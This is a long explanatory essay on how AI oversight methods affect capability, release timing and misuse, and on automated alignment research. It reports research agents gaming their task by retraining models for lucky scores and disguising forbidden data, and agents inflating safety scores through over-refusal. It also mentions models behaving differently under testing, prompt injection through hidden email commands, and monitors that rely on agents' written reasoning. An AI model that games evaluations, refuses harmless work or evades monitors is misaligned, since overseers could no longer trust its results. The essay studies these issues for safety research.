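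Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone. These results are direct evidence of better oversight, which the step-grading experiments didn't provide.

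The capability effect was also large. McAleese and colleagues estimated that without the special training, a model would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many of the inserted bugs. A tool that finds bugs is valuable to any software company, and possibly to attackers looking for weaknesses in other people's code. It can also clean up training data. CriticGPT found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training examples that people had rated as flawless, and most of those examples weren't about code.

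OpenAI had published work on models that criticise their own answers in 2022, so the idea was already public. In the experiment, ordinary ChatGPT, with no training as a critic, caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. This suggests that a company that kept building larger models would have ended up with a good code reviewer anyway, though probably later.

Critiques have since become part of how developers train models to reason. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* groups written critiques of individual steps with step graders, as a way to give partial credit when checking the final answer provides too little information. This overlap between oversight and capability work had begun by 2023, when Lightman and colleagues gave their largest models extra training in mathematics. More than a quarter of the text they used was data about grading critiques.

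### Methods that did not spread

These four methods are well known because they spread, and companies had a reason to adopt methods that improved their products. The four are therefore a biased sample of oversight methods. Suppose researchers invent 20 oversight methods, and five of them add a lot of capability. Companies adopt four of those five and only one of the other 15. Someone who studies only the adopted methods will find that 80% of them added a lot of capability, but the figure for all 20 is 25%.

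Debate has added much less to capability. Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 hoping to start with RLHF and then move on to debate, but debate did not work well on models the size of GPT-3. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues described the research on debate and similar methods as mostly about multiple-choice questions on short science-fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. Debate had helped those judges, but it had not yet given companies a noticeably stronger model or done much for the safety of real products. Its small effect on capability may only reflect how little anyone had managed to use it.

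| Method | Safety problem | Capability added | Adoption | Without these researchers | Safety delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Goals that nobody can write as a formula | Raters preferred a model to one over 100 times larger | Standard for chatbots | Very likely, perhaps a year or more later | Fewer invented facts and better behaviour, but more convincing errors |
| AI feedback from principles | Too many labels for people to supply or read | Small at first, larger once developers used it for other skills | Common, often with criteria written by experts | Probably soon, since similar work came out months earlier | Fewer harmful answers and a readable standard |
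| Step-by-step grading | Right answers from bad reasoning | 72.9% against 63.8% on recent exams | A supplement to checks of final answers | Others had already published a version | Mistakes are easier to locate, but effects on honesty are unknown |
| Critique models | Errors that human reviewers miss | Worth about 30 times the pre-training compute for finding inserted bugs | Critiques help to train reasoning models | Likely, as general models improved | More thorough human reviews |
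| Debate | Answers that people cannot judge directly | Little by 2024 | Mostly research | Unclear | Better judgments in small experiments |

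## How a working oversight method can still raise risk

An oversight method could do harm without making a model more capable, though added capability is the usual complaint about RLHF and its successors. The method might lead a company to release the model too early, or help a developer or government with bad aims get a system that obeys it. Comparing the model's general ability before and after using the method would not reveal either effect.

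### Visible and hidden problems

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that solving some safety problems can make a disaster more likely. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or commonly overlooked. A few researchers may know an illegible problem well, but the people who decide whether to release a system don't.

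The argument has four premises:

1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system, or let others release it, while it has a problem they can see.
2. Solving that problem removes their reason to wait, so the release comes sooner.
3. Hidden problems remain, and they don't delay the release because nobody in charge knows to ask about them.
4. An earlier release leaves researchers less time to solve the hidden problems.

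Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value for anyone mainly worried about human extinction or a comparable disaster. Work on hidden problems doesn't lead to an earlier release. Making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, since leaders will then wait for a solution. But once the problem is visible to leaders, solving it may do harm if other problems are still hidden.

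Dai's examples of visible problems include a model that says it wants to wipe out humanity and one that helps terrorists build biological weapons. Dai at first gave no examples of hidden problems, expecting readers to dismiss them. A follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), lists many, including open questions in ethics and decision theory and flaws in popular alignment proposals. A more everyday example may be a model that reasons well when somebody can check its answers but badly otherwise. Its test results would look excellent, because tests contain only questions that somebody can check.

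Oversight methods fit the argument well because customers notice many of the faults they fix. A lawyer notices an invented court case, and a programmer notices code that crashes. Customers are less likely to notice a convincing wrong answer, or a model that behaves well only when it expects a test. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives a reason outside pressure may not correct this. A company that wants to satisfy regulators, auditors or the public will choose safety measures that convince them, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most.

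John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people often solve visible problems in ways that make hidden ones worse. He commented that this effect is more direct than false confidence and worries him more. His main example is RLHF, and the experiment in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing supports his view.

### A release with two problems

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that reads its customers' email. The visible problem is that the agent obeys commands strangers hide in messages, so an attacker could take over thousands of copies at once. The hidden problem is that it gives bad advice on questions whose answers take years to check, and governments will rely on that advice. If unsolved at release, the visible problem carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and the hidden problem carries a 10% risk.

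Ordinary work would solve the visible problem in 24 months, and a new oversight method would solve it in 12. A few researchers are working on the hidden problem, and the chance that they have solved it rises by two percentage points a month. After 24 months that chance is 48%, which leaves a risk of 5.2% (0.52 × 10%). After 12 months it is 24%, which leaves a risk of 7.6% (0.76 × 10%).

| | Company waits for the visible problem to be solved | Company releases after 12 months regardless |
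|---|---|---|
| Without the method | 5.2% | 12.2% |
| With the method | 7.6% | 7.6% |

Combining both risks gives 1 − (0.95 × 0.924), or about 12.2%. If the company would have waited, the method raises the risk of catastrophe even though it works perfectly. If the company would have released the agent anyway, the method lowers the risk. With these numbers, the method raises the risk on average only if the chance that the company would have waited is above about 66%.

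That threshold depends heavily on how dangerous the visible problem is. If the problem carries a 10% risk instead of 5%, the threshold rises to about 79%. If the problem is embarrassing but carries no risk of catastrophe, the method can't reduce the risk, and any chance that the company would have waited makes the method harmful. Dai's argument is therefore strongest against work on faults that deter customers without endangering anyone.

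The example also shows why Dai considers it so important to make problems visible. If somebody convinced a cautious company that the bad advice was a serious problem, the company would wait until researchers had solved both problems.

### Do leaders wait?

Many of Dai's readers doubted the first premise. One pointed out that about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another thought Anthropic would never delay a model's release over flaws in the document describing how the model should behave. Redwood Research's post predicts that companies will go much further and run a risk of AI takeover of perhaps 10% or 20% a year.

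Dai replied that the argument still applies to whichever problems would delay a release. That is true, but there may be very few such problems, and someone would have to identify them before advising researchers to avoid them.

Competition makes waiting harder. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race in which unsafe moves paid more and brought faster progress, but made a setback more likely for a player who won or tied. Falling behind led people to make more unsafe moves. The players bore the risk of a setback, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on other people, so companies may have even less reason to hold back.

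Companies might also respond to better safety methods by taking more risk, as some drivers do when they wear seat belts. Economists call this risk compensation. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to companies competing to build AI. In the model, a company can get a more powerful system by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but companies may use up the benefit by aiming for higher performance.

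Companies that don't care about safety will already be pushing performance as far as they can, so they can't respond to a safety breakthrough by pushing further, and the breakthrough makes them safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* draws the odd conclusion that safety research may help most when companies are careless. It also reports that a breakthrough can raise total risk, but only under assumptions that are very unlikely to hold in practice.

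Hidden problems could make that outcome more likely. The model treats safety as a single quantity that companies can weigh, but companies can't weigh risks they can't see. Suppose a company tolerates a 2% risk from visible problems, and its AI system also has a 3% risk from hidden ones. An oversight method halves the visible risk. The company then builds a more powerful system, which brings the visible risk back to 2% and raises the hidden risk to 4%. The total risk rises from about 5% to about 6%, while the company believes it has stayed within its limit.

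*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a reason to expect the opposite. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race at top speed or, roughly speaking, keep pace with safety research.

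If racing would make each firm's profits grow by 10% a year, pacing gives up a fraction 1 − g of that growth. Two firms that are level with each other and with safety research are both better off pacing when

yearly risk of disaster from racing > (1 − g) × 10%

Pacing is better if the risk of disaster is above 5% a year when safety research moves at half of top speed, or above 2% when it moves at 80%. Faster safety research therefore encourages pacing by reducing what a firm loses by it. But in the same model a lower risk of disaster encourages racing, so an oversight method could encourage either pacing or racing, depending on whether it speeds up safety research or makes racing less dangerous. Even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race, because each firm may race if it expects the other to.

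Fudenberg and Koh wrote after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. If companies follow through, Dai's first premise becomes more plausible, and so does the harm. When a pause ends once researchers solve a list of known problems, each solution brings the end closer, regardless of what the list omits. Dai suggests that the most important hidden problem may be that leaders don't realise they shouldn't base their decisions on visible problems alone.

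### Partly visible problems and dangerous ones

For simplicity, Dai treats visibility as all or nothing, but acknowledges that it is a matter of degree. One reader replied that trying to solve a partly visible problem is often a good way to make it more visible. For example, a team that builds a lie detector for AI models will probably collect striking cases of models lying, which could alarm a board of directors long before the detector works.

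Whether a problem is visible also depends on who is looking. Another reader suggested that many safety researchers already choose problems that executives can't see yet but will see by the time AI becomes dangerous. The solution would then be ready when the company needs it. On this view, most oversight research addresses hidden problems, and Dai and these researchers disagree about what executives will notice in time.

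Visible problems are also practical to work on because researchers can study them in real models and test whether a solution works. The best time to make progress may therefore be just after a danger becomes obvious. Dai acknowledges Christiano's related argument that people may have to align current models before they can learn to align much more powerful ones.

Some visible problems are dangerous enough to justify working on them even if that brings a release forward. One reader said the post had slightly reduced their concern about AI-related chemical, biological and nuclear threats. That seems like the wrong lesson, because several companies might release a model that could help someone start a pandemic, and the danger remains if even one of them doesn't wait for a fix.

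Wentworth was suspicious of any argument that people should avoid making something better because others will respond badly. Dai answered that the case against capability research has the same form, since a more powerful model does harm only if somebody deploys it too soon or fails to secure it. The two cases differ in degree, because capability research creates the dangerous system, while an oversight method changes when people use that system and also removes one of its faults.

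### Obedience to the wrong people

A comment on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* predicts that markets and governments will adopt only the parts of alignment research that make AI serve them. In that scenario, the danger comes from a method that does exactly what its user wants.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers AI that is better than people at practically all intellectual work. A misaligned system of this kind might take power from humanity, while a small group could use one aligned with it to dominate everyone else. Someone planning a coup needs an AI system that reliably follows instructions over many months. Better alignment can therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover but increase the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power.

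Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think this tradeoff is inevitable. A system aligned with everyone's interests would have no outsiders to harm. Partial alignment might be enough to prevent a takeover without making the system reliably useful to people who want to do harm, but it could also make the system useful to them without preventing a takeover. A system is statically aligned with a general if it shares his goals today, and dynamically aligned if it also adopts his new ones. Dynamic alignment would be much more useful for a coup, but static alignment can become misalignment when people change their minds.

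They argue that much depends in practice on who can retrain the system. They examine RLHF, AI feedback based on written principles, and representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by inserting patterns into its internal activity. A developer can use any of these to make a model more or less honest, and a small amount of further training can undo earlier safety training. Thieves who steal the model or governments that coerce its developers can also use these methods directly, while ordinary users mostly have to rely on jailbreaks.

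Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call this speculative. They see less danger in robustness research, which tries to keep a system's behaviour stable when people give it unusual or hostile inputs. They don't want to abandon alignment, because a method that raises the risk of misuse may still be worth using if it lowers the risk of AI takeover by a larger amount.

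### Alignment methods and censorship

Ball and Hackemann (2026) make a similar argument about current models in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. The training that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. They cover training-data filtering, RLHF, training on written guidelines, and controls on a finished model, such as hidden instructions and filters that block certain answers.

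Much of their evidence comes from China. According to press reports they cite, its internet regulator requires developers to test models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare another 5,000 to 10,000 that a model must refuse to answer. About half of these concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. They also describe Musk's promise to "fix" Grok answers he disagreed with, apparently by changing its hidden instructions. This kind of control can be crude. After Grok was instructed to be more "politically incorrect", it gave antisemitic replies and praised Hitler.

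Ball and Hackemann don't call for an end to alignment research. They argue that without safeguards, chatbots can harm vulnerable users and help criminals, and that the danger grows as AI acts more independently. They want independent audits, tests for censorship, and enough competing models that no company or state controls what people can find out. They also consider the objection that governments have other ways to censor AI, such as banning foreign models.

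Reducing human supervision also removes people who could refuse to help misuse a model or expose those who do. To make a chatbot praise a president using RLHF, a government has to recruit and brief many raters, any of whom might refuse, do the job badly or talk to a journalist. With AI feedback, a few loyal engineers can write "prefer the answer that shows the president in a better light" and let a model make 100,000 comparisons. Ball and Hackemann mention that guidelines are also easier to change than a collection of human preferences.

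Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose that every technical paper on alignment include a short dual-use assessment of whether its method makes AI easier for irresponsible or malicious people to misuse. This would take little effort, but similar requirements have had discouraging results. Ball and Hackemann cite a review of the impact statements in papers from a major 2020 conference, which found that most were superficial and focused on benefits. The conference that published Ball and Hackemann's paper allowed many researchers to use a stock sentence. An assessment would be more useful if it answered specific questions. For AI feedback, these could include who can run the method, what it costs, and whether it works as well with the instruction about the president as with one about honesty.

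### Which oversight methods are affected

Neither paper on misuse analyses debate, weak-to-strong training or label-free training, so part of this table extends their arguments to new cases.

| Method | Risk of earlier release | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | High, since it fixes faults that customers notice | High, but it needs many cooperative raters |
| AI feedback from principles | High, for the same reason | Higher, since a few people can set the standard |
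| Critique models | High for ordinary bugs, lower if they reveal faults nobody knew about | Low for finding bugs, higher if a censor uses them to screen answers |
| Debate | Low so far, since few products depend on it | Low unless a developer trains a model on the verdicts |
| Weak-to-strong training | High if leaders trust results they can't check | High if the weak labels express a censor's wishes |
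| Label-free training | Similar to weak-to-strong training | Lower, since it is poor at teaching preferences the model can't infer |

An oversight method that uncovers hidden faults can also delay a release. If a critique model finds an unsuspected back door, it makes a hidden problem visible, which is what Dai wants. A company should therefore record the new faults a method finds as well as the old ones it fixes.

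### What would count as evidence

Nobody has documented, from beginning to end, a case in which an oversight method caused harm by leading to an early release. That would require company records showing that a known fault was holding up a model and that the method's success settled the release date. It would also require finding a hidden problem that researchers could have solved in the time lost. The formal models show that companies might respond to safety progress by taking more risk, and the race experiment shows that people do take more risk under competition, but neither involves a real release.

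Companies could collect better evidence fairly cheaply by having managers write down, before adopting a method, which problems are delaying a model and when they expect to release it without the method. After ten or twenty releases, they could check whether models came out sooner than expected when the method solved one of those problems, and whether the faults that appeared afterwards were ones nobody had listed.

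The evidence of misuse is stronger, because governments and companies already use alignment techniques to control what chatbots say about politics. But the best-documented cases involve lists of forbidden questions, hidden instructions and filters, rather than the newer oversight methods. They also don't show how much less effective censorship would be without alignment research. The evidence that aligned AI makes a catastrophe more likely is weaker still, because the systems Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss are hypothetical.

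Researchers could measure part of the effect by training two copies of a model never to criticise the mayor of an invented town, one with human ratings and one with AI feedback. They would record how many hours of human work each copy took and how often it still criticised the mayor. If AI feedback produced an equally obedient model with a hundredth of the human work, that difference would directly measure how much labour AI feedback saves a censor.

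## Automating alignment research

AI agents can also do the research that produces safety methods. A company running thousands of these agents on alignment might solve problems that would take the few hundred people in the field decades. But it could also use them to make models more capable, and that work may be easier to automate.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the fullest test so far of automated alignment research, in which agents train other models to behave better. The work was done at Anthropic and followed the spring 2026 study in which nine agents devised weak-to-strong methods.

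The agents worked on ten failures, one at a time: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying commands hidden in a document or web page), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each, the researchers picked a small open model (two to seven billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

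1. Four AI "librarians" search the literature and write a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 each propose a training method, and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Another copy of Opus 4.8 reads the code. It rejects any method that trains on benchmark questions or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. Each approved method trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scores the result.
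5. The agents read one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark,

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The overall result is the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43. If it does nothing for the third, the overall result is zero. An agent therefore can't do well by raising the score on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

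According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. The sycophancy figure is low partly because it is a geometric mean, which a single low score can pull down sharply. The best method closed about two thirds of the gap on one of the three sycophancy benchmarks and a third on another, which implies that it closed less than a tenth on the remaining one.

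The agents' winning method against deception asks the small model plain questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, and records the answers. It then asks again under pressure, for instance offering a tip for a false answer or claiming that the capital is Sydney, and trains the model to give its original answer. A model trained only on such cases might learn to contradict everything users tell it, so the method includes matching examples in which the user's claim is true. Nobody had to label answers, because the model's own served as the training data, but people had supplied the benchmarks that defined honesty.

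### Tests the agents never saw

Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden, in files that only the scoring program could open, to catch methods that merely fitted the tests. The top method for each failure beat the original model on its hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used.

Several benchmarks were necessary for each failure. When the agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, their method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2% of the gap on one benchmark they had never seen and widened the gap by 12% on another.

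The final test was Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and tries to provoke bad behaviour from another over several turns. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 1 is safest. The trained models were safer than the originals in almost every comparison, but the gains varied widely. For prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the possible improvement. For deception, it fell from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28%, although the same method had closed over 80% of the gap on the benchmarks.

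In these audits, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking did as well on deception as the winner. The improvements between that method and the winner may therefore have raised benchmark scores without making the model any more honest in conversation. Chen and colleagues leave this question open because they examined only four methods for each of two failures.

### A check for losses but not for gains

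Methods that damaged the model's general ability scored zero. General ability was tested with 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions, such as a word limit. A method scored zero on these grounds only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score on one of these tests lay entirely below the interval for the original model.

The check used so few questions that it could miss a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop is small enough to be chance, but if every result were a coin toss, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. The true odds are less extreme because the ten runs used the same prompts and only five models. Even so, Anthropic's statement that the agents succeeded "without degrading capabilities"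 is too strong.

The check also had no upper limit, so a method that raised the mathematics score by 20 points would have passed. This makes sense if the aim is to keep a model useful, but it means the check can't detect a capability externality.

There was probably little capability gain to detect in these ten methods. MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of them, and mathematics scores for seven, while instruction-following got worse. The methods don't look like capability gains presented as safety. The research system that found them could have a larger effect on capabilities.

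### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write down each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average.

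The comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as a fair contest. The people described a method for somebody else to implement, and they never saw a score or had a chance to fix the method. An agent whose method failed the capability check could make a small change and resubmit it, but a person's idea that failed simply scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of that many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Researchers at leading labs, with more time and better resources, might also have done better.

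Anthropic puts the agents' lead at 20% when it compares the best method with the best human idea. The gap looks especially wide in its figures for deception, which are 85% for the agents and 20% for the people, but the 85% is an average of the agents' best results from several runs, while the 20% is an average over the ideas of six people.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the GPUs, while one researcher working eight hours would cost $1,200.

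Chen and colleagues then gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and compared them with 30 runs that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests the agents didn't need help choosing a training method. But people had already done much of the work that requires judgment. They chose the failures, wrote the rules, and read about 25 questions and 25 answers from each candidate benchmark to see whether it measured the right thing.

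### Sonnet 5 trains an early version of Opus 4.8

In the main experiments, a strong model trained weaker ones, but future labs may want to use a current model to align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme.

Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once, using ratings from Petri. The researchers rejected any solution that made one of the failures significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested. Sonnet 5 could write training data but couldn't invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's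 full alignment training, reached 72%.

The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples. Published methods for training open models have used between 300,000 and 1.4 million human or machine preferences, though for a wider range of purposes.

These results are impressive, but the trial was only a mild test of a weaker model aligning a stronger one, because the two models were close in capability. On an index that combines many capability tests, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and Opus 4.8 scored 158. Sonnet 5 also worked directly towards the Petri rating, so the 65% may include some fitting to that audit. Anthropic's full training has to deal with problems the audit leaves out, such as political bias. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers now give models much of their skill as agents.

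If the result holds up, it would ease a shortage of labour for safety research. It could also lead to earlier releases, which would leave less time to find the faults that nobody yet knows how to measure.

### Could the agents raise any score?

Very little in the system is specific to safety. The formula for the share of the gap closed works equally well for chess or tax law. Replacing the deception benchmarks with mathematics benchmarks, and the capability check with a safety check, would turn the system into an automated capability researcher. Anthropic has published the code, so others could try this.

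There are reasons to expect automated alignment research to work at least partly. In the spring study, similar agents raised the performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure based on correct answers. Training models on their own majority-vote answers has also greatly improved their performance in mathematics.

On the other hand, Chen and colleagues excluded any benchmark on which the original model scored below 5%, because the model might lack the underlying ability. The agents therefore worked on things the models could already do some of the time. Half an hour of training can change how often a model tells the truth, but it probably can't teach the model much organic chemistry. The same system might raise many capability scores a little and then stop improving them.

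Two longer runs show how the agents behave when there is an easy way to get a high score. Twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour in a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, the best permitted solution scored 21.6 out of 100. Another solution scored 48.0, partly by refusing more harmless requests than the researchers' limit allowed. Of the 73 solutions the researchers rejected in that run, 69 broke this limit. Without it, the agents would have delivered a model with a higher safety score that was much less helpful.

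The agents sometimes broke the rules. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods from the main study as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent retrained the same model hoping for a lucky score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents disguised forbidden training data. The reported results include none of these methods. The monitor worked partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models might not.

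The system could probably raise many other scores, but only as far as the model's existing knowledge and a short training run allow. Whether it does safety research depends on what people ask it to measure and which shortcuts they block.

### Should people make AI better at alignment research?

Many alignment problems have no benchmark. Researchers still have to work out what an AI system should aim for, or whether an argument for a system's safety is sound, and current models are poor at this sort of reasoning. In 2026, safety researchers disagreed over whether to deliberately make models better at it.

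Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, two AI safety researchers, favour automating alignment research. They argue that an AI system fit to take over this work would have to be broadly aligned, good at AI research and good at messy conceptual questions. They would rather hand the work to a less capable system than wait for a more dangerous one, so they want to develop the skills that alignment research needs sooner, without raising general capability much. Wei Dai has made a related proposal to make AI systems better at strategy so that they could help arrange a pause in AI development, but acknowledges that this could also make matters worse.

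Critics reply first that AI lacks the same skills for alignment research as for capability research. An agent that reasons badly about vague questions, or is unreliable when nobody can check its answers, will be poor at both. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* made a similar observation earlier but presented it more positively. John Wentworth had argued that the most likely route to disaster is sloppy AI work that looks good enough, rather than deliberate scheming. The essay suggests that, if he is right, alignment and capability researchers share an interest in making AI output less sloppy.

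Supporters answer that good ideas are harder to identify in philosophy than in engineering. A developer who wants a model to have original engineering ideas can have it attempt millions of problems, run the results, and reward the one attempt that works. The developer can't do this for a question such as what people should want from AI, because nobody can reliably pick out the one good answer among a million. Someone trying to speed up AI engineering would therefore be unlikely to start with philosophy. Supporters also compare such training to teaching a model Ainu, a language with very few speakers. The model could become much better at discussing ethics in Ainu without becoming better at ethics.

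The comparison is fair for some skills but not all. Deciding whether moral claims can be true probably has little to do with designing a neural network. But judging which of ten vague research ideas deserves a month of work is useful in both fields, and an automated alignment researcher would have to do it every day.

Another objection is that a training technique can spread to other subjects even when the skill it taught doesn't transfer. Reasoning models grew out of asking models to "think step by step", and a technique that teaches philosophy might also teach business strategy. The history of RLHF and AI feedback supports this worry. Supporters respond by recommending data sets over new techniques, such as records of philosophers' discussions or test questions about decision theory. Training on a narrow subject often improves little else, at least on a small scale, and a general technique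 would be valuable enough for a company to find it anyway.

Improving AI for alignment research could also bring powerful AI closer, leaving less time to pass laws, campaign for a pause or develop ways to verify how much computing power a country uses. These projects can take years, and better AI assistants may not speed them up much. Supporters reply that companies already spend enormous sums on general skills, so a small safety team will hardly advance those skills further, while better assistants would add a great deal of safety labour.

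Critics doubt that a small team can find large improvements if companies have already made the easy ones. Supporters can answer that companies have neglected philosophy because few customers pay for it, but that answer works only if the skill is narrow. Suppose a training set makes safety researchers 5% more productive for a year, which is worth about 18 days of the field's progress, but also brings powerful AI forward by one day. If each lost day cancels out ten days of safety progress, the net gain is 8 days. If the skill is more general and brings powerful AI forward by three days, there is a net loss of 12 days.

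Finally, critics argue that lack of trust in models limits automated alignment research more than the models' lack of skill does. Models still flatter and mislead users and ignore their own guidelines. They will probably get better at conceptual research anyway as they become more capable, but nobody knows whether people will be able to rely on what they say about their successors. It might be safer to work directly on problems such as models behaving differently when they notice they are being tested.

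Supporters think current models are already trustworthy enough to be useful. They find Claude Opus 5.5 much more helpful with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 was. They also note that some fixes for misalignment, such as a grader that is harder to fool, closely resemble ordinary capability work.

The August study fits both views, because the agents were useful despite occasional cheating. But they were useful because a hidden test could show whether a method worked. No such test exists for the skills in dispute, so people would have to trust the agents more, with less evidence. The critics have the better case on this point. Supporters have a better case on philosophy data sets, which probably have little effect on capabilities.

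Some supporters also worry that safety teams could speed up the development of dangerous skills that few others are working on, a risk critics pay less attention to. Companies already train models to write code, so a safety team adds little there. But few companies train models to find weaknesses in the measures that keep AI systems under control, so a safety team that did this could speed up progress in that skill.

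### Why capability research may be easier to automate

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI may speed up safety research less than capability research because safety is harder to measure. An agent that finds a way to train a model with half the computing power can confirm that it works by running the old and new methods and comparing the scores. If another agent makes a model stop lying in tests, the better score is weak evidence of honesty, because the model may have only learned to recognise tests.

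Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each idea took half an hour to train and the benchmarks already existed. More serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and observing even one may take many long runs. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Some failures also have no benchmark, because they are too new or were too minor in weaker models for anybody to write one.

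The difference in how easily AI can automate capability research and safety research may shrink. Testing a model on week-long tasks takes a long time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Much safety research, by contrast, uses short experiments, such as collecting thousands of examples of an AI system inserting a back door into code. Many safety experiments also need far less computing power than testing a new pre-training method, which can require an expensive training run. A thousand extra automated researchers working on pre-training may therefore spend most of their time waiting for GPUs.

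Automation still favors capability research over safety research, though these points make it uncertain by how much. An agent can quickly test ways to make training cheaper, improve coding tools and clean data. In safety research, it can run quick tests mainly for faults that people have already noticed and learned to score. Automation could therefore speed up work on known faults while leaving hidden ones to a small number of people.

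Even if AI doubled the speed of both alignment and capability research, lawmakers, regulators and the public would have half as long to prepare for each new level of capability. Chan and colleagues also point out that researchers whose routine work is automated could spend the extra hours checking AI output or advancing capability further.

### What companies measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from this. Several concern human oversight, such as how often AI-written code contains faults that reviewers missed, and how often AI systems try to sabotage research. Four of the others could help to compare safety with capability research:

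| Measure | Possible comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks of research tasks | Agents' scores on safety tasks and capability tasks | Most existing benchmarks test software engineering |
| Trials of people, AI systems and mixed teams | How much AI adds to each kind of research | Expensive, and results depend on who takes part |
| Staff surveys | Time saved by safety teams and by pre-training teams | People misjudge their own productivity |
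| Headcount by team | Whether safety or capability teams shrink as AI takes over work | Funding and company plans also change headcount |

They consider benchmarks and surveys the easiest starting points for companies that want to compare how much AI helps safety research and capabilities research. A survey would cost very little. If safety researchers reported saving five hours a week and pre-training researchers reported saving fifteen, the exact numbers would be unreliable, but a gap that size would deserve attention.

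OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 working days of activity for every working day by a person. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that agents were by then completing 46% of the staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models.

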